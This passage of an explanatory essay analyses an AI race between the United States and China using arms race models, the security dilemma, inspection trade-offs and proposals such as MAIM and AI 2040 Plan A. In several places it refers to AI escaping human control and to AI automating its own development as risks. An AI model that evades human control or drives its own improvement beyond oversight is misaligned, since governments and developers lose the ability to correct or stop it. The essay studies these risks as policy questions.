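| Reaction to the rival | Arms each after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
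|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = *l* = 0.5 | 8 | 18 | 20 |
| *k* = *l* = 1.5 | 13 | 224 | 2,948 |

In the first row, *kl* is 0.25 and both countries' arms settle at 20. In the second, *kl* is 2.25 and their arms soon double about every 1.4 years.

Contented countries can also race. If the strong reactions stay at 1.5 but both grievances are −10, the balance is again at 20 and unstable. Two countries will disarm if they start with 19 each but arm without limit if they start with 21 each. Richardson suspected that defensiveness causes much of what people blame on aggressive intentions.

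Richardson tested the model on the years before 1914. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of lecture notes, reproduces the figures he used. He treated trade as the opposite of arms and estimated that goodwill between the two alliances could offset £195 million of defence spending a year. France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary together spent £199 million in 1909 and £289 million in 1913. The excess over £195 million grew from about £4 million to £94 million, slightly more than doubling every year, as it would in an unstable race.

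Richardson's fit rests on four data points. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, warns that the same curve could come from a growing arms industry inside each country, or from both countries reacting to a third. Later statistical work has found little evidence of stable equations of this kind. India and Pakistan fitted them better than most pairs of countries from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern broke down at about the time both became nuclear powers.

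Smith's warning matters even more for AI. Anthropic's compute bill nearly quadrupled in a year, but its customers wanted more than it could supply, so the bill might have grown just as fast without a rival. Missiles cost money every year and earn nothing, which keeps *α* positive. A data centre can earn enough to fund the next one, so *α* may be close to zero or even negative, and spending can then grow without fear of a rival. Rising budgets therefore can't show that AI developers or their governments are in an arms race.

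Adding competitors can also make the race less stable. If each of *N* identical countries reacts to the combined arms of all the others, and *α* is 1, the race is unstable when *k*(*N* − 1) is greater than 1. The threshold for *k* is therefore 1 with two countries and about 0.09 with twelve. This result probably overstates the danger among a dozen AI developers, who are likely to watch the leader more closely than the total.

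### The security dilemma and Jervis's two questions

Richardson's contented countries that arm anyway are in a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make another less safe and prompt it to respond. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that the dilemma's severity depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether offensive weapons can be told apart from defensive ones.

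Suppose a state needs *c* dollars of arms to be safe from each dollar of its rival's arms, and the same arms serve for attack and defence. If *c* is 0.5, two states that each have $100 billion of arms have twice what they need, and both can cut back. If *c* is 2, each needs $200 billion, and once both have that, each needs $400 billion. This is equivalent to Richardson's condition. If each state adjusts its arms towards *cy* at speed *α*, where *y* is its rival's arms, then *k* = *αc*, and the race is stable when *c* is below 1 and unstable when *c* is above 1. If a state can buy protection that is useless for attack, such as a fixed fortress, its rival has no reason to respond.

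| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons look alike | Most dangerous, since even peaceful states must arm against each other | States alarm each other, but both can be safe |
| Weapons look different | Peaceful states can show that they are peaceful, but aggression may pay | Safest |

Experts disagree about whether AI favours attack or defence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) collects the reasons for thinking that it favours attack. AI might help design biological weapons, find the submarines and mobile launchers that carry a rival's nuclear missiles, or build an impenetrable missile defence. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon doubts the claims about nuclear forces. He argues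 that no state could rehearse a disarming strike under real conditions, and that the defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random and keep its systems off the network. He also argues that even a much richer state could not safely invade a nuclear rival. He is more worried that AI will put weapons of mass destruction within reach of small groups.

AI can therefore favour defence in one kind of conflict and attack in another. Fearon's argument is convincing for the conquest of a nuclear power, which is what "dominance" often implies, but it gives little reassurance about engineered diseases or covert cyberattacks. Fearon also assumes that leaders will see the situation as he does. In the same collection, Karl Mueller points out that stability depends on what leaders believe. A government that wrongly thinks its rival is about to disarm it may still strike first.

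There is more agreement that AI for attack and AI for defence look alike. A system that finds flaws in software can repair or exploit them, and outsiders can't tell which its owner intends just from knowing that the system exists. AI is therefore probably in the upper row of the table, and in cyber conflict it may well be in the most dangerous cell.

Some of this uncertainty might pass as the technology matures. Sarah Kreps thinks the long period before AGI, when nobody is sure what anyone else has, is more dangerous than its arrival, so a faster and more open race could be safer. Miles Brundage replies that speed is the danger, because rivals cut corners on safety. Kreps's proposal also depends on the race staying open, but states that fear each other usually want to hide what they are doing.

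### When arming is a mistake

Charles Glaser, in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?* (2004), asks whether a state that joined an arms race had a better option. If its rival was determined to expand, arming may have been its best policy even if war followed, since the rival's hostility could have caused both the race and the war. Arming was a mistake if restraint would have left the state safer, as when the rival was only frightened and the new weapons confirmed its fears.

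George Downs, David Rocke and Randolph Siverson argue in *Arms Races and Cooperation* (1985) that an enforceable treaty can end an arms race that is a Prisoner's Dilemma but not one that is a Deadlock, because in a Deadlock at least one side prefers racing to mutual restraint. The build-up can look the same from outside in both cases.

A state needs to know whether its rival is frightened or hostile. In this invented example, a frightened rival copies whatever the state does, while a hostile rival builds regardless. The table gives the state's payoffs.

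| | Frightened rival | Hostile rival |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 3 | −6 |
| State builds | 1 | 0 |

If *p* is the probability that the rival is hostile, holding back is worth 3 − 9*p* and building is worth 1 − *p*. Building is the better policy only if *p* is above 25 percent. That threshold falls to 12.5 percent if the loss from falling behind a hostile rival is 14 instead of 6. It rises from 25 to 37.5 percent if building carries an expected loss of 1 from the risk that the state loses control of its own AI. Two advisers who agree on how likely China is to be hostile can therefore disagree on whether to race, because one is more afraid of Chinese dominance and the other of losing control of AI.

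A state that builds when *p* is 10 percent has overinvested by its own benchmark. But two states that each put *p* at 30 percent will both build and each receive a payoff of 1 instead of 3, although neither has reasoned badly. They have overinvested by their joint benchmark, and only better information about each other, or a limit that both can trust, would have prevented it.

Sceptics of arms control think that rivals often have hostile aims. An occasional paper from the US National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026) argues that such rivals won't limit the capabilities they consider critical to those aims. It adds that Washington tends to keep its side of an agreement long after its opponents have stopped, because it wants to protect the arms control process. A treaty could address this second problem, weak enforcement, by letting either side withdraw after a breach. The first objection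 is harder to answer, but the United States and the Soviet Union were hostile and still agreed to limit missiles. Those limits have not lasted. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, note that New START, which capped American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026.

### Why inspections can make a treaty impossible

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that fear of secret cheating can't fully explain why states so seldom limit their arms. A state that wants to prove its honesty can open its bases to inspectors, but inspectors who see enough to confirm that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it.

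A simplified version of their model, with invented numbers, shows how this can rule out every treaty. State A inspects state B, and the treaty saves them 20 in total compared with an arms race. A gives B part of that saving as a reward for not arming. If B cheats, its secret programme has a 10 percent chance of success and an expected gain of 5 after costs. B loses its reward if the programme succeeds, because everyone can then see the weapons, or if inspectors discover it first.

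If B cheats, it loses its reward with probability 0.1 + 0.9*τ*, where *τ* (tau) is the probability that inspectors catch an unfinished programme. B therefore stays honest only if the reward is at least 5/(0.1 + 0.9*τ*). A keeps the rest of the 20, but it will break the treaty if it could gain more by using what its inspectors have learned to attack B. In the last two columns, that gain is 30*τ* if inspections reveal a lot about B's defences and 15*τ* if they reveal less.

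| Chance of catching B | Reward B needs | Left for A | A's gain from attack, revealing inspections | A's gain from attack, discreet inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17.9 | 2.1 | 6 | 3 |
| 40% | 10.9 | 9.1 | 12 | 6 |
| 60% | 7.8 | 12.2 | 18 | 9 |
| 80% | 6.1 | 13.9 | 24 | 12 |

If inspections are revealing, A would always rather attack, so no treaty can last, however many inspectors B admits. If they are discreet, a treaty works in every row except the first, where inspectors catch too little and B's reward uses up nearly all the savings.

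Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three periods that together account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections even though it had nothing to hide, because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses. Limits on battleships worked better because spies could count the ships. During the Cold War, most agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor without entering the other's territory.

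The trade-off need not be permanent. In a later book, Vaynman argues that political upheaval at home, such as a change of leader or social unrest, can make rivals uncertain enough about each other to try an agreement. Rivals that had expected deception may then take a calculated risk on a treaty with intensive inspections. Mueller expects both the United States and China to change leaders in the foreseeable future, probably before AGI arrives.

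### Inspecting a data centre

Nearly all military technology has a civilian counterpart, but this hinders some arms control agreements more than others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) assessed 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves on how easily military uses can be told from civilian ones and how widely the technology is used across the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors have to look more closely when the uses are hard to tell apart, and they see more secrets unrelated to the treaty when the technology is widely used.

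| | Narrow use | Use throughout the economy and armed forces |
|---|---|---|
| Military uses are easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreement possible with limited inspection |
| Military uses are hard to tell apart | Nuclear technology: intrusive inspection needed, but states can accept it | Drones and cyber weapons: almost no agreements |

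Vaynman and Volpe call the last cell a "dead zone" for arms control, and in their chapter of the 2025 collection they put AI there. Inspectors at a nuclear power plant learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft, but inspectors who examined an AI model's algorithms and training data might learn a great deal about the country's army and industry. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

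A satellite image of a large data centre doesn't show whether its chips are guiding drones or designing medicines. To find out, inspectors might need to see the customers' data, the developer's training methods or even the model itself. Inspectors who walked through the building would also see where the power and cooling come in, which is information a saboteur could use.

The severity of the problem depends on what the treaty limits. Vaynman and Volpe assume that inspectors must separate military AI from civilian AI. Inspectors wouldn't need to make that distinction to enforce a cap on the number of advanced chips, or on all training above a certain size. Outsiders could partly check a cap on chips from a distance, much as spies once counted battleships. But such caps would also restrict harmless civilian work.

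Inspectors can also limit themselves to a single measurement. According to Fujimoto and Benz, a 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. A device that reported only whether a data centre had exceeded a limit on training would likewise make inspections more discreet, in the sense used in the table for states A and B. Fujimoto and Benz stress that nobody has an equivalent test for whether an AI model will do harm. Some limits on hardware might therefore fall outside the dead zone, but limits on what models can do, or what governments use them for, probably would not.

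Vaynman and Volpe instead propose that the leading states and companies form a cartel and agree to make military AI recognisable, for instance by running it on separate hardware. They point out that American and Soviet long-range missiles became easy to distinguish from space rockets because the missiles went into underground silos, while the rockets stayed on open launch pads. Such an agreement could help governments limit AI weapons later, but it would not change the speed of AI development.

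### What AI shares with weapons

The fear of falling behind is much the same in the AI race as in an arms race between states. In 2024, a commission set up by the US Congress recommended a programme to develop AGI like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Both races also involve planning for the worst case. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than lag behind a rival. AI companies conceal their best research, but Rendall and colleagues don't yet see the level of secrecy and technology controls found in the nuclear arms race. The American government has even allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

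Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments led the development of nuclear weapons. A president can cancel a missile program, but slowing AI means restraining companies with their own investors and customers. These companies also know more about the technology than officials do, and a foreign threat helps them argue against regulation. Fujimoto and Benz add that AI may change so quickly that the systems covered by a treaty are out of date by the time negotiators finish it.

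AI also earns money in peacetime, so a country that holds back gives up more than military strength. The savings that make arms control attractive are therefore smaller for AI, or even negative, unless AI is dangerous enough that avoiding the harm makes up for the lost income.

The largest difference is that an AI that escapes control could endanger everyone, including the country that built it, whereas a reliable missile endangers mainly its target. Richardson's equations can include this danger. In the unstable example above, suppose each government also cuts back by 0.3 for every unit of AI that either country has, because it fears losing control. Its reaction to the rival falls from 1.5 to 1.2, and the restraint from its own stock rises from 1 to 1.3. The race becomes stable and settles at 100 units each. If the cut is only 0.2, the reaction to the rival (1.3) still exceeds the restraint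 (1.2), and the race continues without limit.

Restraint depends on leaders believing in the danger, and Rendall and colleagues think that many will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they experience it. But even rivals that race have a reason to share safety research, since neither gains if the other loses control. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon.

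### Whether the United States and China are racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that there was no race to AGI, and in their paper with Rendall they still doubt that the United States and China are racing to superintelligence. They argue that China does not obviously talk or act in public as if it were trying to reach it first, and that the repeated loosening of American chip controls suggests Washington has not consistently raced either. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2026) that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of those actors probably believe the story, while others may exaggerate the threat. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies.

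A false belief that a race is under way can start one. In Richardson's model, two contented countries with 19 units of arms each would disarm, but if a rumour frightened both into building 2 more, they would race. Rendall and colleagues likewise fear that China may feel compelled to compete if American leaders keep saying there is a race.

Those who favour staying ahead reply that a Chinese lead would be dangerous however it came about. Amodei argues that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would neglect the risk of losing control of AI and that, even if they avoided disaster, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. China could gain such a lead by working steadily while the United States slowed down, so his argument doesn't depend on whether China is racing today. Leopold Aschenbrenner added in 2024 that a country with a comfortable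 lead can use part of it to work on safety, while one in a close race cannot.

Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner's plan depends on too many things going right. China would have to let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first. Washington would have to spend its lead on safety, in which the Trump administration has shown little interest, and nobody could be able to use the American monopoly to set up a dictatorship at home. Bauschard agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop, but he thinks only some Chinese leads would matter. A system that could attack American infrastructure undetectably or irreparably would be a serious threat, while a lead on benchmarks might disappear with the next release. He notes that Amodei warns of AI escaping human control, yet treats it as a controllable weapon when he writes about China.

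The two camps are partly estimating different numbers in the earlier table. Whether China is racing affects the probability that it would exploit American restraint, and whether its lead would be dangerous affects the harm if it did. Ó hÉigeartaigh could be right about the probability and Amodei about the harm. The evidence on Chinese intentions is also weaker than it looks, because it comes largely from public statements and behaviour, which a government with a secret programme would try to keep reassuring. That evidence is still a reason to look for proof that China is racing before spending as if it were.

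A large lead in AI may provoke a rival to attack. Bauschard cites a March 2025 report by the research group FP Analytics, which warned that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the American projects before their advantage became permanent. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over seemingly harmless research. They think war would be more likely if one side could see that the other's AI had begun to improve itself rapidly.

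## Deterrence by threat of sabotage as an alternative

Governments may decide not to race for AI dominance if they expect rivals to sabotage any project that gets too far ahead. The best-known proposal based on this idea borrows from nuclear deterrence.

### What nuclear deterrence needs

Deterrence means discouraging an action by ensuring that whoever takes it would lose more than they gain. Under Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), each nuclear power can devastate the other even after a surprise attack. If a country has 400 missiles and a first strike destroys 95 percent of them, the remaining 20 could still destroy 20 cities, a loss that no plausible gain from war would justify. The RAND political scientist Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that this guaranteed retaliation was the true source of peace between the nuclear powers in the Cold War.

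Retaliation deters only if the attacker expects it. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a nuclear launch is unmistakable. The victim can see the missiles in time to respond, knows who fired them and can be almost sure its own missiles will get through. Both governments know this in advance.

### The proposal of March 2025

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang, applies similar reasoning to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. A state might dominate its rivals if it alone controlled such a system, or destroy them if it lost control of one. Either risk would give rivals reason to disable the state's project before it was finished. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the resulting standoff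 Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

*Superintelligence Strategy* presents mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) partly as a description of the present. It argues that the great powers can already spy on and cripple each other's AI projects, because frontier AI depends on a few enormous data centres and on companies with weak security. It also recommends MAIM as a policy, which is a separate claim because governments might sabotage each other's projects without making anyone safer.

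A state would start with espionage and covert interference. If the rival carried on, the state could escalate to open cyberattacks, then physical strikes on data centres, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Escalating in steps gives the rival several chances to back down.

Several measures are meant to keep the standoff stable. Governments would discuss which projects they consider intolerable and agree on ways to inspect them. They would build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They would also limit the centres' fortifications, deliberately leaving projects exposed to avoid alarming rivals.

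Unlike retaliation under MAD, sabotage under MAIM is meant to prevent the feared event. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They argue that because sabotage works by stopping the project, MAIM doesn't need a surviving force for retaliation, or even a known attacker. But a victim that has to guess who attacked it may retaliate against the wrong country. The United States and China could also respond with nuclear weapons, which Iran didn't have.

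MAIM can work as intended only if rivals notice a bid for dominance in time and can delay it long enough to matter. The threat must also be believable, and carrying it out must not start a war.

### Noticing a bid for dominance in time

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that rivals can watch each other well enough for deterrence to work. He argues that chips and data centres are easier to track than the ideas that make them more productive. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025, although China's AI industry was already closely watched. Spies might also fail to report a breakthrough in time because it happens too quickly or at one of many separate laboratories. And spying on a project to judge its progress looks much like stealing its secrets to overtake it.

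A government might miss a real bid, or it might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and conclude that a bid had begun. Suppose a rival makes a bid in 5 percent of years, and intelligence agencies detect 90 percent of bids but raise a false alarm in 10 percent of ordinary years. Over 100 years, they would raise about 4.5 correct alarms and 9.5 false ones, so only about a third of alarms would be correct.

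A government might attack anyway. If missing a real bid is nine times as bad as attacking by mistake, attacking is the better choice whenever the chance of a real bid is above 10 percent. The government would then attack after every alarm, and two in three attacks would hit a rival that had made no bid. If the agencies cut false alarms to 1 percent of ordinary years, more than four in five alarms would be correct.

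Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is a danger of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They also expect the decisive stage to take months or years, which would give rivals time to respond, and they want inspections to supplement spying. They argue convincingly that the race itself creates the danger, but a policy of attacking suspicious projects makes each false alarm more dangerous than it would be if governments only watched each other.

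### How much delay is enough

A simple model shows what the threat has to achieve. Suppose a state gains *P* if it achieves dominance and loses *C* if a rival stops its project, both compared with never making the bid. If *q* is its chance of finishing, racing pays when

*qP* > (1 − *q*)*C*,

which means that *q* must be greater than *C*/(*P* + *C*). If *P* is 100 and *C* is 10, the state races when its chance of finishing is above 9 percent.

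Suppose sabotage always works once the rival detects the bid. A project that takes twelve months, with a 10 percent chance of detection each month, finishes undetected with probability 0.9¹², or 28 percent. The table gives this probability for other cases.

| Time from recognisable bid to dominance | 10% chance of detection a month | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 73% | 51% | 22% |
| 6 months | 53% | 26% | 5% |
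| 12 months | 28% | 7% | 0.2% |

The threat deters the state in only three of these nine cases, the ones below 9 percent. Good intelligence helps little if the final stage takes only three months. If the state values finishing at 20 instead of 100, because it fears losing control of what it builds, the threshold rises to 33 percent and the threat deters it in six cases.

The loss from being stopped matters just as much. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, Iskander Rehman and his RAND colleagues object that a state that halts its project loses essentially the same thing as one whose project is destroyed by rivals. If so, *C* is close to zero and the state might as well try. With *C* at 1, the threshold is 1 percent, and the threat works in only one of the nine cases. The objection is slightly overstated, because sabotage could also damage AI services the state would have kept by holding back.

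Sabotage might only delay the project. A leader nine months ahead of its rival would still be ahead after a three-month setback. In the case with a 7 percent chance of finishing undetected, if sabotage has an even chance of delaying the project for long enough, the state's overall chance of success is 53 percent, so it races. Sabotage would have to work about 98 percent of the time to deter it.

In *Refining MAIM*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), David Abecassis doubts that sabotage can be that reliable. A developer can restore an earlier saved version of its model and repair or replace its equipment. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it might have reached. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis has seen, the United States and China repeatedly sabotaged each other's projects, but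 both projects continued more slowly.

A heavier penalty could make up for unreliable sabotage. If *C* rises to 100, the threshold becomes 50 percent, and sabotage has to work only about 54 percent of the time. Strategists call this deterrence by punishment, as opposed to deterrence by denial, which only makes the project likely to fail. Abecassis thinks MAIM would have to rely on punishment, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI, which would make it much more dangerous.

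Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat can be useful even against a state that races anyway. Such a state would have to spend time and money protecting its data centres, which would slow it down. Rivals could also reserve their strongest threats for the riskiest methods of development, giving the state a reason to choose safer ones. Slowing a state down and encouraging safer methods is a more modest and more believable aim than stopping bids for dominance.

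### Red lines and the will to act

A red line is a limit that triggers the threatened response if a state crosses it. The main one proposed for MAIM is an "intelligence recursion", in which many AI systems design the next generation without human involvement.

But a state can approach this point gradually. Suppose AI does 30 percent of a company's research this year, and the share rises by five percentage points every few months. No single increase seems to justify a war, but after twelve of them AI does 90 percent of the work. Wildeford and Delaney call this the salami-slicing problem. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had already begun to speed up its own development, so the approach to this point may have begun unannounced.

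Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can deter even if the limit that triggers it is inexact. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no country seems willing to test how destructive it would have to be. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that "AGI" is too vague to serve as a red line but think governments could make the limit clearer through regular talks.

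The comparison with a cyberattack is imperfect because the victim of a blackout knows it has been harmed and can decide how to respond. Under MAIM, a government would have to act before any harm had occurred, based on a forecast its own experts might dispute. An ambiguous limit may therefore deter less in AI than in cyberwar.

Governments also need a way to check whether the rival has exceeded the limit. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that threats of sabotage could force a rival to accept inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, because the state making the threat can't monitor the limit until the inspections begin. States could avoid this by starting with what they can already see, such as large data centres, and demanding closer inspection later, but their early threats would then rest on the weakest evidence.

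Even a state that is sure of its evidence may hesitate to attack. Governments treat training AI as normal business and missile strikes on data centres as acts of war. Wildeford and Delaney note that the first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer risking American dominance to risking such a response. Mazarr adds that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other country without nuclear weapons.

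Hendrycks and Khoja respond that attitudes can change, and that the idea of mutual assured destruction (MAD) would have seemed absurd in 1930. They also point out that intelligence agencies already spy on rivals and prepare cyberattacks against them, and need little justification to do so. But agencies would most readily take the steps that delay a project least, and it is hardest to believe that they would take the steps that might stop it.

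### Whether sabotage would lead to war

The critics at RAND worry most about escalation. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr warned that MAIM could create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side studying the other's projects almost to the point of paranoia. Arnold describes how this could turn into war. If each government expects the other to attack as soon as it suspects a breakthrough, each has a reason to attack first.

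Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the race itself creates this danger, and that a government without other options might go straight to preventive war. MAIM would at least offer smaller steps and regular talks first. They think a secretive race between heavily protected projects would be more frightening.

Their argument depends on whether governments would otherwise consider attacking. According to Mazarr, most reports suggest that Chinese experts do not expect China to be at a profound disadvantage soon and see the competition as gradual. If so, telling Beijing to be ready to sabotage American projects could create the fear that MAIM is supposed to manage. If Chinese leaders are already afraid, or become so after a sudden American advance, agreed steps would be more useful.

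Mazarr proposes nearly the opposite policy. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely and protect their infrastructure well enough that an attack would achieve little. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many uneven steps, none of which would let one country suddenly dominate the others. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also argues for making the AI industry more resilient.

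Both approaches aim at stability, but deterrence by sabotage requires data centres that a rival can attack, while Mazarr's plan requires well-protected ones. Protection gives a rival less reason to attack, but it also makes a bid for dominance harder to stop. Mazarr's plan is therefore safer if he is right that no single advance can be decisive, and more dangerous if he is wrong. It would not do much to reduce overinvestment either, because he wants the United States to keep investing so that it never falls decisively behind.

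In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates how likely MAIM is to happen. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that it would delay American development by at least six months through sabotage, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war. Multiplying the three gives about 25 percent. The result would be 15 percent if each estimate were ten percentage points lower, and 39 percent if each were ten points higher.

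Delaney thinks whether MAIM is desirable depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how much a slowdown would help with safety, and how much worse a future shared with China would be than one led by the United States. Suppose a race produces safe AI 50 percent of the time and a slowdown forced by threats produces it 80 percent of the time, unless war breaks out first. If war is as bad as unsafe AI, the threats are worthwhile as long as they carry less than a 37.5 percent chance of war. For an American who values a shared future at only 70 percent of an American-led one, the limit falls to about 11 percent. Someone who thinks a race would also produce safe AI 80 percent of the time has no reason to accept any risk of war.

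### What kinds of racing the threat could curb

MAIM is meant to deter any state from trying to leave all the others behind. In the model, the threat makes such a bid less attractive by reducing the chance of winning the prize and adding a penalty for failure. It could therefore reduce the overinvestment that comes from governments hoping for permanent dominance or fearing a rival's.

The threat of sabotage has much less effect on rivals that advance together. A reply posted under Wildeford and Delaney's article points out that a state's security depends on the gap between its AI and its rival's, not on how capable either one is. Two countries could stay level while both developed AI much faster than safety research could follow. Neither would threaten to dominate the other, but together they would use up the safety margin. The same reply suggests that stealing a rival's model could count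 as a kind of sabotage, since it narrows the gap. Theft would also give more actors access to the model without slowing development.

MAIM's supporters want states to respond to the danger of losing control as well as to a growing gap. But leaders would have to take that danger seriously while their own companies were doing the same kind of research.

The threat of sabotage could even add to the rivalry among companies in one country. Suppose one of four American companies expects to gain $5 billion by crossing the red line, but doing so would expose the four to sabotage with an expected cost of $12 billion, shared equally. The company would bear only $3 billion of that cost, so it would still gain $2 billion, while the other three would lose $9 billion between them. The risk of sabotage thus adds to the costs that a developer's speed imposes on others. To prevent this, the American government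 would have to limit its own companies, perhaps with a licence or a common rule like those already described.

Below the red line, companies can race as before. A line at fully automated research would leave most of the competition of 2025 and 2026 untouched, including duplicated spending and hurried safety tests. It might also encourage companies to get as close to the line as possible, so they would be ready if the arrangement failed.

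Abecassis therefore favours an earlier limit, for example on making advanced chips or on gathering large numbers of them in one place. In the table above, this would be like moving from three months' warning to twelve. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose such an agreement, in which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict dangerous research and the scale of AI training. An earlier limit would slow companies as well as states, but it would also delay useful AI, which gives each country more reason to refuse it.

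### From threats of attack to agreed switches

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which combines a US-China agreement with a milder form of the same threat. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group wants to delay superintelligence to 2040. In its scenario, superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2030. The group stresses that it is recommending this course, not predicting it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, told Semafor that people can enjoy the growth AI brings only if they avoid its risks.

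80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a podcast interview with Kokotajlo, sets out four principles for a deal between two governments. The governments would prohibit rapid, automated AI research, publish what happens in the data centres that train frontier models, and let several companies in several countries reach similar capabilities. If the deal broke down, each side could use switches it held to destroy the computing power the other had built since the deal began.

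These switches would serve the same purpose as sabotage in MAIM, but both sides would have agreed to them beforehand. A government could stop its rival without bombing anything, so the threat would be easier to believe and less likely to start a war. But a government could also misuse the switches, for instance by threatening to pull them during a dispute over Taiwan. The switches would also leave each side with whatever computing power it had before the deal.

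By making developers publish their research, Plan A would also weaken the rivalry among companies, as in Gan's model. MAIM mostly ignores that rivalry.

The most worrying objection concerns what happens if the deal fails. According to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, the plan pauses software progress from about 2030 but lets the world's computing power grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of research, as Gan assumes, a 10,000-fold increase would make research 100 times as fast once the pause ended. The switches are supposed to prevent this by destroying the new chips. The plan would therefore depend on them most when one side had the strongest reason to disable them.

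In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman doubts that the two countries could verify such a deal. Plan A aims to cover about 99 percent of the world's AI compute within roughly three years, although by its own assessment many of the necessary inspection systems don't exist yet. Even success might leave a lot of compute hidden. If 1 percent stayed hidden while the total grew 10,000-fold, the hidden part would be 100 times as large as all the compute that existed at the start.

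Other versions would involve more countries. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a state with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might turn to preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. Some proposals would give such states, or European countries without a leading developer, an agreed role in stopping dangerous projects. An international body might hold most of the world's frontier compute, and each member could cut off its use.

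Having more states watching makes a bid harder to hide but produces more false alarms. Suppose each of three states has a 10 percent chance each month of detecting a real bid, and a 10 percent chance of raising a false alarm in a year without one.

| Who can stop the project | Chance that a year-long bid escapes | Chance of a false alarm in an ordinary year |
|---|---|---|
| One state | 28% | 10% |
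| Any one of three states | 2% | 27% |
| Any two of three states, acting together | 19% | 3% |

If any state may act alone, the most nervous government decides whether sabotage happens. Requiring two states to agree is better on both counts than relying on one, but only if they judge independently. Allies that share intelligence are likely to be misled by the same errors.
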